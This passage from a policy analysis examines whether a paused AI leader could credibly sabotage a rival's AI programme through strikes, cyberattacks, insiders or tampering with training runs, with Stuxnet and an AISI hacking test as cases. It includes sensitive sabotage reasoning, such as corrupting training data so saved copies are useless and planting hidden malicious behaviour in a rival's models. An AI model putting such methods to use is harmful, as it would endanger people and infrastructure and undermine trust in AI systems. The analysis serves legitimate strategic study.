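But progress may depend less directly on chips. In Cotra's simple model of software research, computing power and researchers' labour have about equal weight, and the researchers would still be there after the attack. One way to represent this is to let the rival's pace follow the square root of its computing power. Losing half the chips then slows it by only 29%, and a six-month delay requires destroying a share

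f = 1 − (1 − 6/r)².

In an invented example, a country has 210 AI sites. Ten large ones each hold 5% of its computing power, and 200 small ones each hold 0.25%. The table shows how many sites the attacker must destroy, starting with the largest, to cause a six-month delay.

| Months to replace the losses (r) | Sites to destroy if progress is proportional to computing | Sites to destroy if progress follows the square root |
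|---|---|---|
| 6 | All 210 | All 210 |
| 12 | 10 (50% of computing) | 110 (75%) |
| 18 | 7 (33%) | 33 (56%) |
| 24 | 5 (25%) | 9 (44%) |

Either side could be right about how many targets a state would have to strike. Five to ten would be enough if the rival's computing is concentrated and its chips are hard to replace, while "hundreds" is about right if the rival can rebuild in six months. Mazarr's objection doesn't account for replacement time, which matters as much as the number of sites.

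Some of the table's assumptions favour the attacker. One is that every strike works. If only eight of ten succeed, the proportional delay with a twelve-month replacement time falls from six months to 4.8. Another is that replacements all arrive at the end of the replacement time. If they arrive steadily, the average loss over the period is half as large, and even destroying everything would delay a rival with a twelve-month replacement time by just six months.

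The most important assumption is that the project already uses all the computing the country can give it. If it needs only a tenth of that computing, the government can move it to other datacenters and accept slower AI services for consumers and businesses. The attacker would then have to destroy more than 90% of the country's computing, or more than 170 sites in this example, before the project ran short. In that case Mazarr is right about the numbers, at least for a rival whose smaller sites can run the project.

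A fixed cap on training is even harder to enforce by bombing. If a rival had a million H100s, the leader would have to destroy 92% of them to keep the rival from exceeding even the loosest cap within a year.

### How a rival could shorten the delay

A rival that expects an attack can try to limit its losses by spreading a training run over many sites. Suppose it uses ten sites with 10,000 chips each. If an attack destroys two sites with six months of work left, the other eight finish in 7.5 months, a delay of six weeks. A single site with all 100,000 chips could lose everything in one night. Spreading the work wastes some computing, and it requires either very fast links between sites or training methods that exchange data less often.

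Dispersal also makes targets harder to find. The ten sites in the example would draw about 10 megawatts each, which Koopmanschap and Barten report is roughly the lower limit for satellite detection. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips each would fall well below that limit, although coordinating a training run among them would be much harder.

A rival could also train its AI in a third country. Brookings notes that location matters much less for training than for answering users' queries, which works better close to the users. The leader would then have to attack that country, perhaps a friendly one, to reach the cluster. But the rival would depend on the host to defend the site and keep it open. The Gulf attacks have already made investors more cautious. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE by name, and the Emirati government is reportedly reviewing its plan for the AI campus, which was first conceived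 at ten square miles.

Mazarr proposes that instead of threatening sabotage, the United States protect its own AI industry by dispersing, concealing, hardening and actively defending it, with spare capacity in case of attack. If China did the same, an American threat to its datacenters would deter it much less. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask states not to harden their projects, but a rival planning a breakout is the least likely to agree.

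The leader may have more control over how long a rival takes to replace lost equipment. Yandex faces a long wait partly because Russia has poor access to foreign suppliers. Chip-making is so concentrated that a leader with influence over the few firms involved could keep a rival waiting much longer, and in the model a longer wait has the same effect as extra strikes. Raising the replacement time r from 12 months to 24 cuts the number of sites from ten to five if progress is proportional to computing, and from 110 to nine if it is proportional to the square root of computing. Without that influence, a leader may have to attack repeatedly. A rival can prepare for a blockade by storing spare chips, and its recovery then depends on how fast it can find power and buildings.

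How long an attack delays a project also depends on the target. An attack on the power plant, which Hendrycks prefers, leaves the chips intact, as the Yandex strikes apparently did, and a rival that can reconnect or move its chips may recover within weeks. This milder attack may not give enough time to a leader that needs more than six months. Ukraine also hit a datacenter that the Russian bank Sberbank was still building. An attack at that stage may endanger fewer people, but it may also cause too short a delay, because the rival can install the chips somewhere else if they have not yet arrived.

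### What survives

A strike can destroy chips and buildings, but the rival's models are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. Yandex lost perhaps 50,000 times as much data, but only from customers who had no backup on its platform. A laboratory that expected sabotage would be unlikely to leave its most valuable file without a backup, and it could store a copy in a bunker far too small to hold a datacenter.

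How long a strike delays an AI project depends heavily on whether the project has backups. For example, a rival might be five months into a training run that needs six months on 100,000 chips when the leader destroys the site. The rival has another site with 50,000 chips. If it has a recent copy of the partly trained model there, the last month of work takes two months, and the run finishes one month late. If it has no copy, it must start again, which takes twelve months, and the run finishes eleven months late.

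The leader's best chance to strike is before the rival finishes training its model. After that, the rival can copy the model to other datacenters and run it there, including on research into its successor. Striking the training site would still slow work on the successor, but the rival would keep the capability that the leader wanted to prevent. An attack is therefore most useful early in a training run, when the rival has the most computing left to do, but that is also when the leader is least likely to have confirmed a breach.

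The rival would also keep its know-how. Its researchers would remember which methods had worked or failed, and might repeat a lost run with fewer resources than the first time. During the months without a large cluster, they could use their remaining chips to improve their software. The delay could therefore be shorter than the loss of hardware suggests.

A single strike might well stop one training run, but it is unlikely to stop a large state's AI programme. If a state with a six-month lead paused for a year, it would have to keep its rival below half of the rival's normal computing power for the entire year to stay ahead, assuming progress is proportional to computing power. If progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, it would have to keep the rival below a quarter. Unless the rival needed a year or more to replace its losses, the leader would have to attack repeatedly,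 while the rival spread its remaining chips among smaller sites that were harder to find.

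## What cyber and covert sabotage can achieve

A leader might prefer to attack its rival's datacenters through their software or staff rather than bomb them repeatedly. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects so that they don't need to use missiles. These attacks are cheaper and harder to trace, but in the earlier example they would still have to delay the rival by more than six months.

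### Kinds of sabotage and their likely delays

Nobody has published measured delays for attacks on a frontier AI project, so the delays below are rough inferences.

| Kind of sabotage | Likely delay | How the rival recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Spying and theft | None directly | Closes the leak, but cannot take back what the spies copied |
| Degrading a training run | Days to a few months, depending on how long the damage goes unnoticed | Returns to an earlier saved copy of the model |
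| Damaging equipment through software | Weeks to months, depending on spare parts | Isolates the affected machines and replaces them |
| Disrupting power or cooling | Hours or days, but months if specialized equipment breaks | Restarts, switches to backup supplies or moves the work |
| Using insiders | Any of the above, plus the time an investigation takes | Finds the insider and rechecks their work |

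Stealing a model doesn't slow the rival, but the commenter who defended the MAIM paper under Wildeford's essay counts it as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would help a paused leader only after the rival had overtaken it, when a stolen copy could let the leader catch up almost at once. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, though American agencies might find it harder to steal a Chinese one. A leader that stole a model would also possess the kind of system it had paused to avoid building, and using it to catch up would amount to ending the pause.

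A power cut stops the chips but usually leaves them intact. It can wreck uranium centrifuges, though, because they spin so fast. *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* (Zetter) cites experts who thought that the attackers behind a 2021 explosion, which blacked out Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably wanted to break the centrifuges as well as stop them. Chips have no moving parts, so an attacker would need to ruin the transformers or cooling equipment to cause a long delay.

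An insider already has access that a hacker would have to gain. Searching for the insider may also delay the rival longer than the damage itself, because a laboratory that suspects its own staff has to restrict their access and recheck months of work. But the leader would need to recruit insiders long in advance, since it may have only a month or two to act after confirming a breach of the pause.

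### Returning to a saved copy

MIRI doubts that tampering with a training run would achieve much. Developers track a model's performance closely as it trains, so they would probably notice interference long before the run finished. They could then go back to a copy saved before the damage began. MIRI accepts that developers might not notice immediately, but expects them to lose some progress at most.

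The delay is therefore roughly

u + c,

where u is the age of the copy to which the developers return and c is the time they need to find the fault and repair it. If they notice after three weeks and spend two more on repairs, they lose five weeks. If repairs take a month, the tampering must go unnoticed for more than five months to delay the rival by more than six.

Covert sabotage might last longer than MIRI expects. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so engineers may mistake sabotage for bad luck. But they are more likely to do so when the damage is small. An attack that slowed training by 5% might escape notice for a year, and would delay the rival by less than three weeks. Halving the speed of training for a year would set the rival back six months, but engineers would be unlikely to attribute that to chance.

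Saved copies are also useless if they were made after the damage. If the attacker corrupted the training data before the run began, every copy will contain the fault and the developers may have to start the whole run again.

### Whether the rival could trust its models

In another reply to the argument from saved copies, Delaney suggests that an attacker could hide malicious behaviour in the rival's models, or merely claim to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to use them for sensitive work.

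This kind of doubt can lengthen a delay because the rival has to return to the last copy it trusts, which may be much older than the last clean one. In the five-week example, if the tampering began three weeks ago but the developers can't rule out that it began four months ago, they lose four and a half months instead of five weeks.

Delaney is mainly concerned with military uses, for which a state would need great confidence in its AI. A rival trying to catch up with a paused leader could manage with less confidence. For example, it could keep using a suspect model to write software, because people and other programs can test the results. Using the model for an intelligence recursion would be riskier, since a compromised model might pass the fault on to its successors.

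The leader could easily lie about having sabotaged the rival's model, and the rival knows this. To be believed, the leader might have to prove that it got into the rival's systems, which would help the rival find and remove the fault. If the leader paused for safety reasons, sabotage could also cause the kind of accident it fears, because tampering could weaken the training that keeps a model under its developers' control.

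### Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI training to Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 after it had attacked the Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The plant used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, and Stuxnet changed the speed of their motors while hiding the change from the operators.

Stuxnet's exact aim is uncertain. Van Dine describes it as slowing or halting Iranian enrichment. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number and set Iran back without being discovered.

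MIRI writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. International inspectors' reports, which Albright and colleagues analysed, support that figure for the centrifuges that broke. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had installed at most 8,692, so the share is between 11% and 12%. The disruption was wider, since Iran had disconnected 1,804 centrifuges, or about 21% of the total, in the worst-hit section of the plant.

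The link between Stuxnet and Iran's centrifuge failures is unproven. The centrifuges could fail at 10% a year without any attack, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet targeted. According to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, no information is available on how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected.

The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges broke, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce. Output rose likely in part because most of the disconnected machines had not been enriching uranium. The worst-hit section had six groups of centrifuges in production in both November 2009 and February 2010. A rival with spare chips might withstand an attack in the same way.

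Repairs took longer, and six groups of centrifuges, nearly 1,000 machines, were still out of use in August 2010. But hundreds of replacements had arrived despite international sanctions that barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment, according to a Washington Post article summarized by Daily Alert. A draft report by Albright's institute, quoted in the article, found that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but did not "even delay the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium." In October 2011 the plant was converting uranium about as efficiently as it had just before the attack, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011).

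Later assessments of Stuxnet are no more favourable to the attackers. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that Iran may have benefited on balance.

None of these accounts gives the delay in months, but the earlier rule for physical strikes allows a rough estimate. If progress is proportional to working equipment, losing 21% of the equipment for a year delays it by about two and a half months, and losing 11% delays it by about six weeks. An 11% loss would have to last more than four years to cause a six-month delay.

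The operation was also slow. An earlier version of Stuxnet was active by late 2007, two years before the centrifuges broke, and interfered with only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious. A leader that has confirmed a breakout cannot wait two years, and if it gives up stealth to cause more damage, the rival will know to look for the cause.

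MIRI expects that a similar attack on AI chips would also miss many of them. Different organizations run different hardware, and an operator who notices the attack can keep it from spreading by turning off the power. The variety of hardware would help protect a country's computing as a whole, but it protects a single frontier cluster less, because thousands of similar chips there run the same software.

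### Evidence from tabletop exercises

MIRI's essay draws on the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Its author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is limited.

The games are weak evidence about what real sabotage would do. The essay does not give the number of games or the size of the slowdown, so a leader can't tell whether the players lost two months or eight. The organizers or players also have to decide how much damage an attack does, and they may simply be assuming the common view that sabotage only causes delays. The games are better evidence that governments would readily use covert sabotage and would not be deterred by it.

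### The AI Security Institute's test

AI has become much better at hacking since MIRI's essay came out in April 2025. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). In April, the best result had been a break-in to a small, weakly defended network.

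AISI spent five months building the cyber test Zero Energy with a security company and did not deliberately leave a way in, as it had in earlier tests. The models had to take control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research, so the test is fairly relevant to an AI laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing.

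Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

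AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, but a government attacking a rival would probably do the same. Such a government might get better results than the models did alone, since AISI thinks human guidance, larger budgets or better supporting software could improve them.

AI can also attack industrial equipment. Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A datacenter's cooling and power systems rely on similar controls.

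These results raise the chance that an attacker gets in, but they don't show how long the victim would take to recover. If each successful intrusion delayed the rival by a month, the leader would need more than six during a year's pause, and the rival would be on guard after discovering any of them.

AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI was letting companies find and fix flaws faster than ever. Some were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in September by Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted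 attacks, though none of them exploited new kinds of weakness (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The attackers' advantage is therefore clearest against organizations with poor basic security. Hendrycks and Khoja put most AI laboratories in that group, but a government that ordered a breakout would probably protect the laboratory carrying it out.

### How a pause could weaken the threat

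If the newest AI provides the best tools for hacking and defence, a paused leader's threat of cyber sabotage will weaken as its rival's AI advances. This is an inference, and no published test has measured it. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of stronger states over weaker ones, an advantage that a paused leader would begin with but might lose.

In the AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy and its successors always did, which suggests that a newer model can make a large difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

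Early in 2026 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to gentic.news. Its previous estimate was eight months. If the rival keeps to the leader's old pace, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's after t months of the pause is

2^((L − t)/D),

where L is the lead and D the doubling time. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leader begins with 2.4 times the rival's capability. They are equal after six months, and after twelve the rival has 2.4 times the leader's. If the doubling time is eight months, the ratio at each end is 1.7. A doubling on AISI's measure doesn't double the chance of a successful attack, so these figures show when the advantage changes hands better than they show how much it is worth.

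The rival's defences would improve along with its weapons. The leader's stock of undisclosed software flaws would shrink as the rival's AI found and fixed them, and newer models might detect intruders that older ones had missed. The leader's own laboratories would also become easier to steal from, and such thefts could eliminate the rest of its lead.

Several things might slow the decline. The leader would keep its spies and experienced hackers, and it could use the chips freed from training to run many more copies of its existing models. It could also improve the software around those models without training new ones. Before the pause, it could gain access to the rival's systems and hold that access in reserve, although a rival that discovered it might think an attack had begun. An attacker needs only one way in, so an older model may be good enough against a badly defended laboratory.

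AISI's test can't settle the matter because nobody was defending the network. A better test would have one generation of models secure and monitor a network while older generations tried to enter it and disrupt a training run. If the attackers succeeded much less often with each generation that separated them from the defenders, that would support the inference. If models a year older still caused long delays, a paused leader would have less to worry about. A leading state could run this test before pausing, with its newest model as the defender and its earlier ones as the attackers.

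## Whether the threat would be believed, and what acting on it could set off

A rival that knows the leader could sabotage its AI project may still doubt that the leader would. In the earlier model, the leader had a 50% chance of deciding to act once it detected a breach. If the rival thinks the chance is only 10%, it will expect sabotage to stop a breakout about 4% of the time instead of 21%. If it also values joining the pause half as much as a successful breakout, it would hold back only if its loss from a failed breakout were about 11 times its gain from a successful one, up from 1.4 times. Better hacking would not solve this problem, because even if every sabotage attempt succeeded, the loss would still have to be about six times the gain.

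### Delaney's three steps in reverse

Delaney's estimate of about 25% concerns a Chinese threat against a leading United States, and there are arguments on both sides of each step.

He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's standing as a great power. China watches American AI closely, and a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did the research. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will ever lead to superintelligence. Even a superintelligence might fail to disable all of China's nuclear weapons, which would leave China able to retaliate.

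If China did expect this, Delaney thinks there is a 60% chance it would attack hard enough to delay American development by six months. No promise from Washington could bind the United States once it was dominant, so China would have reason to take large risks beforehand. Fear of escalation could deter China from attacking, as could the hope of staying close behind by copying or stealing American models.

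The last 60% estimate is for the chance that the United States would back down. Delaney thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But hawks might see a negotiated slowdown as surrender, and Washington might suspect a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

Two readers who commented on the essay disagreed with the numbers in opposite directions. One doubted that the Party's leaders would ever be confident enough of the danger to risk a war over it. The other thought there was a 90% chance that China would be worried enough to attempt sabotage. He put the chance of low-level operations such as hacking at 95% and the chance of direct strikes at 20%. These figures are not quite comparable with Delaney's 60%, which requires six months of delay, because a hacking campaign could go on for years without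 causing that much.

The roles change if the United States has paused and threatens a China that has not. Washington must now fear a Chinese breakout, attack it, and make China back down. That fear may be at least as likely as before, because a government that stopped its own laboratories for safety reasons has already accepted that AI could be extremely dangerous.

The second step of Delaney's argument changes most when applied to a pause. In that argument, China attacks because it has no other sure way to prevent an American monopoly, but a paused leader can resume its own AI development without killing anyone. The rival will therefore expect the leader to resume development long before the leader bombs anything. Sabotage becomes more likely than resuming only when resuming would be too slow, as it would be if the rival's AI were already recursively improving itself.

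The third step may get easier when the leading state has paused. Delaney expects a state to provoke escalation if it sabotages its rival while racing ahead, but a state that has paused is only asking its rival to pause too. The rival's government could also present a halt as its own decision about safety, as Delaney suggests an American president might do in the original case.

These changes may roughly cancel out. As an invented example, if the first step stays at 70%, the second falls to 40% and the third rises to 70%, the product is about 20%. A leader would still need some reason to think its own position was much better than the one Delaney assessed.

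### Deterring the attacker

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness of a sabotage threat is that the other side can deter it. They cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader deciding whether to attack an American AI project would have to consider that possibility, and might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

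If the United States paused, it would face a similar problem. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which would rule out a nuclear response to hacking or conventional bombing. But an American president could not be sure that China would keep this promise, and China has many other ways to retaliate, including attacks on American bases, satellites and power grids.

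China might also mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Delaney notes that if China struck with its long-range missiles, the United States apparently could not know that the strike was non-nuclear. The United States has more conventional weapons that can reach China, but some of the bombers that carry them also carry nuclear weapons.

A rough calculation shows how much risk of war a leader could accept. Let V be the value to the leader of stopping a breakout and W the harm from a war. Let q be the chance that the alarm is correct, s the chance that sabotage works, and e the chance that the attack leads to war. Attacking is worthwhile only if

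q × s × V > e × W,

so e must be below qsV/W. The table uses the earlier 60% chance of success and the earlier figures for the reliability of alarms.

| Harm from war, compared with the harm from a breakout | Highest acceptable risk of war after one alarm (37% reliable) | After a second, independent alarm (76%) | If the breach is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 22% | 46% | 60% |
| Three times as great | 7% | 15% | 20% |
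| Ten times as great | 2% | 5% | 6% |

Quiet tampering with a training run might carry less than a 2% risk of war, but the risk from a missile strike on a nuclear power's homeland is very likely higher. The calculation also overstates the benefit of sabotage, because it ignores the attacker's option of resuming its own AI development instead. If resuming would avoid half the harm from a breakout, the benefit of sabotage is only the other half, and every figure in the table falls by half.

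Threats of the mildest attacks are therefore the most believable, but those attacks probably cause the shortest delays. A rival has the least reason to believe a threat to set off a nuclear explosion high above its territory, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics and power grids over a wide area. Delaney ranks this as the most severe of the attacks he lists and expects it to set AI development back by years.

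A rival could make the threat less credible just by promising to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens them, and hides their progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. A Chinese government planning a breakout could adopt the same strategy against a paused United States. It could declare that it would treat an attack on a datacenter like any other attack on Chinese territory. Washington would then have to judge whether it was bluffing.

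### Changing what counts as provocation

As long as governments see AI training as a normal commercial activity, a state that fires missiles at datacenters will look like the aggressor, and its leaders will find the strike harder to order. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM can work only if governments come to regard frontier training runs, or the construction of large datacenters, as acts of war.

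Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, they write, but it was the basis of superpower relations within a few decades. They expect officials who understand superintelligence to become more willing to disrupt it, and to find such attacks easy to justify at home and abroad. They also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make threats of sabotage a form of self-defence.

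Such norms can change, as they did with nuclear weapons, but mutual destruction became a familiar idea only after the United States had destroyed two cities with them and both superpowers had spent years building arsenals. A leader that pauses for a year needs the norm to change before its rival breaks out, so it can't wait for a catastrophe to persuade people.

A public pause might make the leading state's threat believable sooner. While the leader trains ever larger models, it can hardly call the same activity by its rival an act of war. Once it has stopped, it can point to a limit that it observes itself, which would be more persuasive if other countries had accepted the limit too.

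Hacking needs less of a change because, as Delaney notes, states already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal. The commenter who separated hacking from strikes adds that this could limit escalation. If China hacked an American AI project, American hawks would have to overcome both the doves and the officials who preferred to hack back. But responding in kind requires both sides to have AI projects to hack, and a paused leader has no frontier training run for its rival to sabotage. The rival could retaliate against datacenters that run the leader's existing systems, but banks, hospitals and government offices may depend on those, so retaliation that would have been limited to AI development during a race could harm civilians during a pause.

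### The RAND critique

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, one of the first detailed responses to MAIM. They warned that a state might attack too early because it had misjudged its rival's progress. Mazarr repeated in his later essay that the threat was not credible, that intelligence would be unreliable, and that there was no clear threshold for carrying it out. The political scientist Sarah Kreps similarly argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that ambiguity before AGI arrives makes miscalculation more likely.

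A threat can be dangerous even if a rival doesn't believe it. The rival might go ahead, and the leader, having prepared for an attack and promised one, might then feel obliged to carry it out.

The standoff could also leave each side ready to act on little warning, even if both governments behaved sensibly. The leader has only weeks to respond to a breach. Its hackers may have secret access to the rival's laboratory, but they will lose it if the rival updates its software or finds them, so they have a reason to use it early. Knowing this, the rival moves its chips to smaller sites, restricts foreign visitors and prepares to retaliate. Those precautions look much like a breakout, which makes the leader more inclined to attack.

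RAND's exercises with policy experts suggest that fear of a deadline would make this worse. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercises, in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first state to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they let officials question the evidence. The participants did not have to answer for a war, so they may have been bolder than a real cabinet would be.

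Hendrycks and Khoja give RAND the same answer they give their other critics, that these dangers come from the race itself. They write that, among rational states without cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable." A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

Whether a threat adds danger depends on how often the leader would have attacked without one. Suppose 1,000 paused leaders each face one rival. As before, intelligence agencies flag 80% of breakouts and wrongly flag 15% of the rivals that comply. Without a declared threat, 20% of rivals break out, and leaders attack after one alarm in ten. With a threat, only 10% break out, but leaders attack after half of all alarms because they have promised to.

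| Out of 1,000 rivals | Without a threat | With a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Breakouts | 200 | 100 |
| Alarms | 280 | 215 |
| Attacks | 28 | 108 |
| Attacks on rivals that were complying | 12 | 68 |
| Breakouts that nobody attacks | 184 | 60 |

In this invented example, the threat deters half of the breakouts and leaves far fewer unopposed. But it also nearly quadruples the number of attacks, most of which hit rivals that had kept to the limit. The threat would add no attacks only if leaders would attack after about 38% of alarms even without it.

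Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is therefore strongest for governments that are already close to using force. It is weaker for a leader that has paused, because a leader that stops racing gives its rival much less reason to attack. The leader still fears a breakout and still has poor intelligence, though the threat causes neither problem. But preparing to attack gives a complying rival a new reason to be afraid.

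A declared threat would also make accidents more dangerous. Large training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and datacenters sometimes catch fire. If the leader has announced that it will sabotage forbidden projects, the rival may blame the leader for a failure it did not cause. The rival would have little reason to believe a denial, since a state that had carried out covert sabotage would deny it too.

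### Why a bargain might not hold

War is expensive, so two states that could foresee its outcome should both prefer a deal that reflects their strength.

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the work of political scientist James Fearon, who identified two main obstacles to such a deal. Each side may hide how strong or determined it is, or one side may be unable to convince the other that it will keep the deal later.

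Both problems are severe in AI. A state can easily hide how capable its models are, and the problem of trusting its promises is worse. Delaney thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and nobody could then punish it for breaking its word. One commenter on his essay put the chance of such an advantage below 10%. If that is right, states would have much less reason to fight.

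A state may choose war over a deal if it expects its rival to grow stronger. In a simple example, two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. The leader has an 80% chance of winning today, so war is worth 60 to it and nothing to the rival. Both would do better with a deal that gave the leader 70 and the rival 30. But if the rival later overtakes the leader, the leader's chance of winning falls to 30%, and war is then worth only 10 to it. The rival could then abandon the deal and offer little more than 10. A leader that foresees this may prefer to fight today, while war is still worth 60 to it.

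In most such cases, the weakening state can do little about the change except fight. A paused leader, however, is causing part of the change itself and can end it by resuming development. This makes preventive war less likely during a pause than the example suggests. But if the leader waits too long to resume, or if its rival has become much faster, it too can do little except fight.

Delaney recommends more transparency but warns that what a state learns might frighten it more. He also suggests building AI that would refuse to help its own government disempower other countries. A rival would need to be able to check that the AI had this property and that nobody could remove it.

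### Washington and China's first bomb

In the early 1960s, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered ways to stop China from building nuclear weapons, ranging from covert sabotage to air strikes. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

Kennedy first sought Soviet cooperation against the Chinese nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested.

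In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political harm or military risk, because the United States would remain far stronger. He added that even a successful attack would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and that American intelligence might not have found all the facilities.

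President Johnson's senior advisers reached a similar conclusion on 15 September. They opposed an unprovoked American attack and preferred to let China test a bomb. But they agreed to look closely at attacking China's nuclear facilities if the two countries began fighting for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. In August, American intelligence analysts had judged a test before the end of the year unlikely, partly because they had underestimated China's supply of material for a bomb.

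| Consideration | China's bomb in 1964 | A rival's breakout during an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the balance of power | Limited, since the United States kept a huge nuclear advantage | Possibly decisive, though experts disagree |
| Delay from an attack | A few years | Often weeks or months, unless the rival struggles to replace its chips |
| Targets | A small number of specialized sites, some perhaps unknown | Perhaps ten sites, perhaps hundreds |
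| Ability to retaliate | No nuclear weapons, but a large army and neighbours to threaten | Nuclear weapons, if the rival is China |
| Alternative to attacking | Deter China from using the bomb | Resume AI development |

The United States decided against attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, even though almost everything in the table favoured an attack more then than it would during an AI pause. A rival that expected the leader to hold back could reasonably cite this history. The exception in the table is the change in the balance of power. Johnson's advisers could accept a Chinese bomb because they expected to deter its use. A president who believed that superintelligence would make deterrence impossible might decide differently, but would have to take analysts' word for it before anyone had seen it happen.

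One case can't establish a rule, and Israel did bomb Iraq's reactor in 1981, though Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The American debate was also mostly secret, so it is evidence about how willing a government is to attack, not about whether an open threat would have deterred China. The advisers' exception for a war that began over something else may matter more today. Delaney makes the same point about Taiwan, where attacks on AI projects would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting.

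### Stokes's report and the Chinese response

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report covers how the arrival of AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. In one of its cases, China comes close to AGI first. This resembles a breakout during an American pause, although Stokes has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough.

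Press accounts made the report sound more warlike than its recommendations are. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that Stokes's idea was to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens." An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), called the strikes a recommendation.

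The report's executive summary makes nine recommendations, none of which is to attack China. The closest is to hold an exercise exploring in what circumstances and by what means Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others are to prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, to track AI progress more expertly, and to discuss AGI with China through diplomatic channels.

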